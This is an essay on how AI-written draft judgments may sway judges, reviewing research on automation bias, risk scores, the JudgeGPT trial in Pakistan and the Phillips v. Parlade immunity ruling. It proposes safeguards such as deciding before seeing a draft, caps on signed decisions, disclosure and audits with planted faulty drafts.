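Even when a court follows a law that reserves a decision for a human judge, software may in effect make that decision. Suppose the mother's request to take her son to New Zealand reaches a judge with a finished draft, written by software, that refuses it. The draft reads well, its citations are correct, and the judge has four more cases that day. She has approved dozens of these drafts and found hardly anything wrong with them, so agreeing is usually sensible. To disagree, she would have to study the whole file and write a new judgment herself, and after a few years of reviewing drafts she may no longer be good at that.

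The model clause partly answers Briggs's question about whether approving a draft still counts as a human decision, because it rules out approval by a judge who hasn't examined the parties' material. But a judge could read every page with the draft's conclusion already in mind. A more demanding test is whether she would have reached the same result if the software had drafted the opposite one, because if she would have approved either draft, the software made the choice.

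English administrative law has a similar test for officials. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Sales (2025) recalled a case in which the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice instead of making his own decision. He warned that officials might come to rely unthinkingly on an algorithm's result. In his view, using an algorithm could be lawful if the official considers all the relevant data, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and exercises oversight that is more than a "token gesture". A judge always has the authority, but whether she also has the time and competence depends on how the court organises her work.

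### What judges did with risk scores

Automation bias can lead a judge to act on bad advice, such as a draft that cites a nonexistent case. It can also lead her to overlook something the machine left out, such as an email missing from the summary. The second kind of mistake is harder to prevent because nothing on the page looks wrong.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to supervise software. He concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected of them, and that the policies made faulty software look acceptable. He wanted agencies to publish evidence that a form of oversight works before adopting it.

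Research on judges has since been less alarming, at least for risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or offend again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Their best evidence is a randomised field trial of 1,891 cases. In some, judges received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool. The judges followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases without it.

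The 70% is easy to misread because a judge who would have released a defendant anyway also counts as following a recommendation to release him. The judges may also have been right to ignore the tool in the other cases, because one analysis found that the tool's recommendations alone produced more errors than the judges did.

Other studies in the review had similar findings. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time, whereas it would be expected to grow if judges were becoming dependent on the tool. However, a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found less imprisonment where courts used such tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. That would reduce an imprisonment rate of 50% to about 39%, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of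 bias.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think these results should ease fears of automation bias in court. That seems reasonable for risk scores in American criminal courts, where most of the evidence comes from. But their review leaves out tools that generate documents.

### Why a draft may be harder to resist

A risk score covers only one question, so the judge must still weigh everything else and explain the result. A draft judgment does all of that for her. It also makes disagreeing more work, because she can ignore a score and carry on as before, but may have to spend the afternoon writing a replacement for a draft.

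Advice can sway judges too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of judges who said they considered many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. They also cite research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. In one experiment, German legal professionals gave longer sentences after rolling a high number on a pair of dice than after rolling a low one. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that a polished AI draft is an especially tempting anchor because it looks like something a lawyer would write. His column is an opinion piece for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, and it doesn't test the idea on judges.

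Judges have signed bad drafts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that two American federal judges withdrew opinions in 2025 after an intern and a law clerk had used generative AI and the judges missed the invented citations. An invented citation is one of the easiest faults to catch, since anyone can look up the case. Two opinions do not show how often this happens, but a judge who misses a non-existent case could easily miss a sentence that the software left out of a psychologist's report.

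Judges have signed drafts by human clerks for generations, but signing a model's draft is different. A judge can tell her clerk which way she intends to rule and ask him why he left something out. Clerks also differ from one another and move on, so one clerk's habits affect a limited number of cases. If every judge in the country starts from the same model's drafts, those drafts may lead them all in the same direction.

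The largest recent experiment with generative AI in courts doesn't settle how much drafts influence judges. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. One group received the AI assistant JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Pakistani judges have strong reason to accept help. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and had 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

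Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that judges trained on JudgeGPT sent an average of 212 prompts during the study, compared with 25 for judges given generic training. To assess quality, the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after training. It chose the later one 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Two experienced lawyers checked its analysis of 90 pairs and agreed with it 70.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

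This is a good sign for the quality of the writing, although a language model may favour prose that another language model helped write. It doesn't show whether the judges would have rejected a bad recommendation. A judgment can become clearer and better organised even as the judge puts less thought into the decision.

### The judge who allegedly left everything to AI

A litigant who suspects that a judge left the decision to software may have trouble proving it or getting compensation. In *No Can Sue*, Yona describes how T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family case, sued Judge Mari Parlade after she denied five of his motions. She had found that they lacked a required heading, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips replied that the heading was there but not in capital letters, and took this as proof that software, not the judge, had read the motions.

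American judges are immune from civil lawsuits over their judicial acts, even when they act maliciously or exceed their authority. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Phillips argued that a judge who leaves the whole decision to AI has not performed a judicial act and has acted without any jurisdiction. A federal court in Nevada rejected both arguments and permanently dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the order. The court reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the dispute concerned a case before the judge. It also found that Phillips had no legal authority for his claim that the judge had acted without any jurisdiction.

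The court therefore held that the judge's alleged total reliance on AI did not remove her immunity. It did not decide whether she had used AI, or whether a judge may lawfully hand a decision over to it. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. A lower-case heading is weak evidence, since a tired person could also miss it.

Litigants can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports, citing Eugene Volokh. Those remedies are usually better than lawsuits, because a judge who feared being sued by every losing party would find it hard to decide independently. But since judges are immune, the threat of paying damages won't make them read their files, so a tribunal has to make reading the file part of how its judges work.

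### Deciding before the draft arrives

The simplest protection is to make the judge decide first. She reads the file, hears the parties, and records her provisional result, with a sentence or two on what persuaded her, before she can open a machine-written draft. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, does something similar in areas of law he knows well, where he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has reached his judgment, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). Briggs raises a stricter alternative, in which the judge writes the draft and AI only checks it.

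The main drawback of making judges decide before they see a machine's draft is the extra time it takes. The illustrative court has 950 reserved cases a year and allows ten hours for each. Suppose a judge needs six hours to hear and consider a case and four to write the judgment. If she decides first and software then cuts the writing to one hour, she finishes in seven hours and the court saves 2,850 hours a year. If she started from the machine's draft, she might finish in three hours, and the court would save 6,650. A finance ministry will notice that deciding first takes 3,800 more hours a year, slightly more than the court spends on all its appeals as of right.

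The provisional decision could also become a formality. A judge in a hurry might write "refuse, welfare" and later take her reasons from the draft, or she might form her view from a machine-written summary that leaves out an important email. She should therefore work from the parties' own documents and name the fact or value that mattered most. The opposite risk is that a judge who has committed herself in writing will ignore a good point in the draft. She must be free to change her mind, and the court can count how often she does and in which direction.

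Alternatively, the software could write a brief for each side instead of a judgment. In the New Zealand case, one brief would make the best argument for the boy's home with his mother and the other for his weekly visits with his father. The judge couldn't simply sign either one. This would be especially useful when one parent has no lawyer. But the judge would have to read two documents instead of one, and if the same model writes both, they may leave out the same fact. Equally polished briefs may also make a hopeless argument look respectable. Each parent should be able to correct the briefs, and the court should vary which side's brief comes first.

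### Time to think and a record of what happened

None of this helps if the judge has no time, and the legal duties of human oversight don't give her more. Brazilian judges average nine decisions per working day, according to a December 2025 study cited by Briggs. That leaves about 53 minutes for each decision in an eight-hour day with no hearings or breaks. Many of the decisions are presumably routine, and an average doesn't show how long judges spend on hard cases. But a judge who kept up that pace with contested relocation cases could hardly read the files, let alone reconsider a plausible draft.

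A court could limit how many reserved decisions a judge may sign. If five judges each sign at most one per working day, they can decide 1,100 cases in a 220-day year, more than the court's 950 reserved cases. But if reserved cases double to 1,900, 800 people have to wait unless the court finds four more judges. The cap protects the quality of the decisions but lengthens the queue, which puts pressure on whoever funds the court. Without a cap, the court could hide the same shortage by having judges approve drafts faster.

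Disclosure is a less burdensome safeguard. Briggs wants complete transparency about how far AI is assisting or replacing judges, so that the public's expectations match what is happening. The most useful thing to disclose would be whether the judge reached her result before or after seeing a machine's draft. A general notice that "AI may have assisted" would be uninformative because it would soon appear on every ruling.

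Judges currently differ in how they use AI, and a litigant usually can't tell what her own judge does. Minnesota Lawyer reports that more than 60% of the 112 American federal judges in a Northwestern University survey had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, and about 22% used one regularly. One judge allowed AI in chambers but had a firm policy against using it to generate "orders, opinions, or communications", according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026).

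Judges also have a reason to keep quiet about using AI. After a Texas district judge told the *Wall Street Journal* how he had used it in an election-law case, an appeal court, quoting a senator, remarked that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (2026) shows that the appeal judges weren't sure he had been talking about the case before them. If judges attract criticism only when they disclose their use of AI, disclosure has to be compulsory. Losing parties will then bring more appeals arguing that the judge left the decision to AI, and the court will need a record to answer them. Besides the drafts and edits that the tribunal already keeps, that record should include the judge's provisional decision. Reading times are less reliable, because a judge can leave a file open without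 reading it.

### A low rate of overruling the machine

Officials cannot tell whether judges are properly reviewing the software's drafts just by counting how often they overrule it. A rate of 2% could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody is reading them. In the following invented example, judges in three courts each review 1,000 drafts of settled, checkable cases and change the result in 20.

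| | Faulty drafts | Faulty drafts corrected | Sound drafts spoiled | Wrong rulings issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Court B | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Court C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

All three courts have the same overruling rate, but only the judges in the first provide useful oversight. A random audit would reveal the wrong rulings in the other two, if the auditors recognised them.

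A high override rate isn't reassuring by itself either. In Virginia, departures from the sentencing tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for black defendants. A study of 62 bail judges found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little about misconduct. The court needs to know which drafts its judges change and whether the changes are improvements.

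### Planting faulty drafts

A court can test whether judges catch faults in drafts by giving them some that it knows are faulty. Airports test security staff similarly, by showing them X-ray images of weapons that aren't in the bag. The court would take closed cases, change the names, insert one serious fault into each draft, and mix the drafts in with the judges' ordinary work. Judges would know that tests take place but not which files are tests. A court official would intercept any order a judge signed in a test case.

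Suppose judges catch 35 of 50 planted faults, or 70%. Fifty tests give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81% by Wilson's method for proportions. With 200 tests and the same result, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%. At seven hours a file, 50 tests take 350 hours and 200 take 1,400. The 1,400 hours are about half of what the court saves by letting software write judgments after the judge has decided.

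If 4% of the drafts in the court's 950 reserved cases contained a serious fault, judges who caught 70% of those 38 drafts would miss about 11, or between 7 and 17 given the interval around the catch rate. This estimate holds only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose that 25 of the 50 drafts contained an invented citation and 25 left out an important fact, and that judges caught 24 of the citations but only 11 of the omissions. The total is still 35, but the court should worry much more about omissions, because judges caught only 44% of them, compared with 96% of the invented citations.

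The results shouldn't be used to discipline individual judges. If 12 judges share 50 tests, each gets about four, and missing two of them could easily be bad luck. Judges also need to trust that the tests won't be used to punish those who rule against the government. The court should publish the combined results and use them to decide whether judges need more time or different drafts.

Planted faults can't test the value judgment itself, since a draft that lets the mother move isn't faulty just because another judge would refuse. The court can instead test whether judges would have decided differently with the opposite draft. It gives 40 judges from several courts the same disguised relocation file, half with a draft that allows the move and half with one that refuses it. If, to use invented figures, 16 of the 20 judges with the first draft allow the move but only 7 of the 20 with the second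 do, the direction of the draft has shifted the result by 45 percentage points. A gap that large would be hard to attribute to chance, and the court should then stop showing judges a draft before they decide.

### Keeping judges in practice

Spotting a bad draft takes the same skills as writing a good judgment, and judges may lose those skills if they mostly review. Briggs doubts that a judge who becomes a reviewer "rather than an initiator" would develop or even maintain them. Sales calls a similar danger among officials "judgmental atrophy". Studies of pilots and doctors suggest that people get worse at tasks they mainly watch a machine perform. It is reasonable to expect the same of judges, but there is still little evidence about them.

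As a precaution, the court could have judges decide some reserved cases without any software. If it chose one in five by lot, judges would decide 190 cases a year this way. Each would take ten hours instead of seven, adding 570 hours in total, a fifth of the time the drafting software saves. Because the choice is random, the court could also compare the results with those in the other 760 cases. If judges refused 50% of relocation requests when working alone and 65% when they had drafts, the software would probably be influencing them. It might take several years to collect enough relocation cases to be sure.

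New judges should handle a larger share of these cases, because a judge appointed after the court adopted the software may never have decided a hard case without it. Experienced judges can compare the software's drafts with years of their own decisions.
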